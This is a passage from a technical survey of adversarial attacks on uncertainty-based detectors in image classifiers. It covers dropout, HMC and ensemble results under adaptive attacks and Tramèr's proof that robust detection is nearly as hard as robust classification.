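Another test used images of a kind the network had not been trained on, such as pictures of clothing shown to a digit classifier. Half the test images were ordinary digits and half were clothing, which the detector should reject. Without an attack, the dropout network scored 83.9%, close to perfect. When the attacker altered the clothing pictures to reduce uncertainty, the score fell to 20.0%. On CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, it fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, about as low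 as the score can go. The foreign images were far from the training data, yet a small change made the network more certain about them than about the images it had trained on. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dropout uncertainty measures distance from the data.

### How far better inference would help

HMC did better than the three approximations on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On MNIST, its score under the adaptive attack was 33 percentage points above dropout's and stayed above the 50% expected from random rejection. Some of dropout's weakness on digits therefore seems to come from its approximate inference, as Smith and Gal had argued. On FashionMNIST, HMC's advantage over dropout shrank to 12 points, and HMC did worse than random rejection. The images are the same size as MNIST digits and the network had the same design, so better inference was not enough even for a slightly harder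 dataset.

This is evidence that near-exact inference would not repair the detector, but the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, since anything much larger would have required a supercomputer. A ResNet-50 has more than 200 times as many. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks would be robust.

It is also unclear how close their HMC runs came to the true posterior. To save memory, they trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100. Each draw moved the weights only a short distance (20 steps of size 0.001), so the draws may all have come from one region of the posterior. If they did, HMC would have shared the main fault that Smith and Gal attributed to dropout. The reported accuracy doesn't resolve this, because it is about 96% on clean digits in the appendix but 99.26% in the main results.

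A longer run on the same small network, started from several points, would test this directly. So far, the experiment shows only that a careful, compute-intensive approximation fails on FashionMNIST, not that exact Bayesian inference does.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can also damage a detector without causing any new misclassifications. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) changed images so that a network became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong, without changing its predicted labels. In one example, a network that had mistaken binoculars for a tank became more confident in that label than in the correct label for a photograph of a real tank.

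The changes can be very small because the image only has to move closer to a decision boundary or further from it, without crossing it. Monitoring the network's accuracy therefore won't reveal them.

To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by confidence, kept the most confident share and calculated its error rate. The table gives this error rate averaged over all possible shares. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the average would equal the network's overall error rate (second column). The attacker had the target network's weights. Budgets are given on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

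| Network and source of the confidence score | Overall error rate | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one pass | 24.0% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| three ResNet-50s | 22.8% | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| five ResNet-50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| ten ResNet-50s | 22.2% | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 28.3% | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
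| VGG16, 30 dropout passes | 26.7% | 8.6% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

For the single ResNet-50, the worst possible value is about 58%, which would require every wrong prediction to rank above every correct one. The attack reached 55.5%, so it almost completely reversed the ranking. Ensembles resisted the attack better at the smaller budget, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones, but at the larger budget the attack defeated them all.

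The dropout rows cover only MobileNetV2 and VGG16, because the standard ResNet-50 has no dropout. In these rows, the attacker ignored dropout and changed the confidence of a single pass with every unit on. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked the predictive entropy of the dropout passes directly, but this did less damage at the larger budget (58.8% instead of 62.3% on MobileNetV2). The same was true when they used the variance between passes as the score. They suspect that the confidence of a single pass gives the attacker better control over the distance to the decision boundary. The result also fits Schweighofer and colleagues' suggestion that dropout passes stay close to the original network, since an attack on that network would then also work on them.

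Saving the images as ordinary 8-bit files could remove much of these white-box attacks, because such files cannot store changes of less than one brightness level. A budget of 0.005 is just over one level, and the attack used about half of it on average. The smaller budget is an eighth of a level. An attacker who alters the numbers just before they enter the network would not have this problem.

The tests without access to the target's weights avoid the difficulty, because they allowed perturbations of up to 0.05 and the attack used the equivalent of five to seven levels. Galil and El-Yaniv built these images on other networks without dropout. The average error rate rose from 9.5% to 27.5% for MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes and from 8.6% to 26.1% for VGG16. The higher figures are close to the overall error rates, so the dropout uncertainty had become nearly useless for ranking predictions.

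Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge a practical weakness in the attack. The attacker has to know whether the network is right about each image, which requires the correct label or another accurate classifier. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that an attacker who only wants to raise uncertainty everywhere does not need labels. It gives the example of a medical system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. Such an attack would make a dropout detector reject good images until its users raised the threshold or switched it off. AUROC tests that leave clean images unaltered do not measure this risk.

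A more general method comes from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Their attacker chooses a whole predictive distribution, $\pi_A(y)$, and looks for the permitted change that brings the model's prediction as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x', D)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x',D)$ is the Bayesian prediction for the altered input, averaged over the posterior. The attacker needs only random draws from the model, so the method works whether the defender uses variational inference or a sampling method such as HMC. A related version steers a single quantity, such as the average prediction or the entropy, towards a chosen value. Most of the experiments are on regression, where the model predicts a number, but the last ones attack the uncertainty of classifiers. Arce and colleagues report that the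 attacks on uncertainty were very effective.

The formula also shows why the dropout detector is so vulnerable. If the attacker chooses a distribution that gives one wrong class a probability of 1, the objective reduces to raising the average probability of that class, which is an ordinary targeted attack on the Bayesian prediction. When the average prediction is confident, mutual information must be low, so this objective alone can fool both the classifier and the detector if the budget allows it.

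### What a strong detector would imply

Each of these attacks defeats particular detectors, so a new detector might still work. Tramèr (2021) gives a general reason to doubt this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, although the classifier would be too slow for practical use.

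In his definition, a detector either gives an image a label or rejects it. It is robust for a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The classifier built from it works for images altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$, it does the following:

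1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

The search always has something to find, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may instead find another accepted image, $x'$, but that image cannot be far from the clean one:

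$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the detector accepts has the correct label, so the classifier's answer is correct. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to search every image in such a region efficiently, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that today's robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. If so, a claim of robust detection at distance $\varepsilon$ deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at $\varepsilon/2$.

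He applied this test to 14 published detectors. He added each detector's false-positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. The result is a lower bound on the robust accuracy that the published figures imply. For 12 of the 14, it was higher than the accuracy of the best available classifier at half the distance. Three of them have already appeared here:

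| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, $L_2$ of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Most of these researchers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, and they had not claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the researchers did not intend them that way. The gap between the two columns suggests how poor those estimates are. The gap is small for Feinman and colleagues, partly because their CIFAR-10 results were modest to begin with.

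LiBRe's results cannot be converted exactly, because an AUROC does not determine the error rates at any one threshold. But suppose that an ImageNet detector with 76% accuracy rejected 5% of clean photographs and missed 5% of attacks with a budget of 16 levels, error rates roughly consistent with LiBRe's scores against oblivious attacks. That would imply a classifier with at least 66% accuracy at 8 levels. In Tramèr's comparison, the best ImageNet classifiers had 30% accuracy at 5 levels and 5% at 13. The drop in LiBRe's score under an adaptive attack is therefore unsurprising.

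The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$. Detection could therefore be easier on digits than on photographs because robust classification is much easier on digits, whether or not the detector uses dropout. The best MNIST classifier in the comparison kept 94% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, so a detector with 94% accuracy at 0.5 is possible in principle. The best ImageNet classifier at a budget of 5/255 guarantees a detector with only 30% accuracy at 10/255.

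The reduction does not prove that strong detectors are impossible. People recognise slightly altered photographs without difficulty, so robust classifiers and the corresponding detectors presumably can exist. The reduction also does not apply to a detector that has to catch only a known list of attacks, or to one whose attackers know nothing about it. Both may be useful, but they should not be described as robust. Finally, the reduction allows detection at twice the distance of the best classification. Two defences with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10 match this almost exactly, with a detector reaching 37% accuracy for a budget of 8/255 and a classifier reaching 39% for 4/255.

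Tramèr's proof does not cover some attacks, such as a sticker placed on part of a scene, because the usual way of measuring a sticker's size does not satisfy the inequality in the proof. He states the proof for detectors without randomness but notes that it extends easily to random ones, which include those that use dropout. He leaves open whether randomness at test time can make networks more robust, and suspects that a similar proof might show that it cannot.
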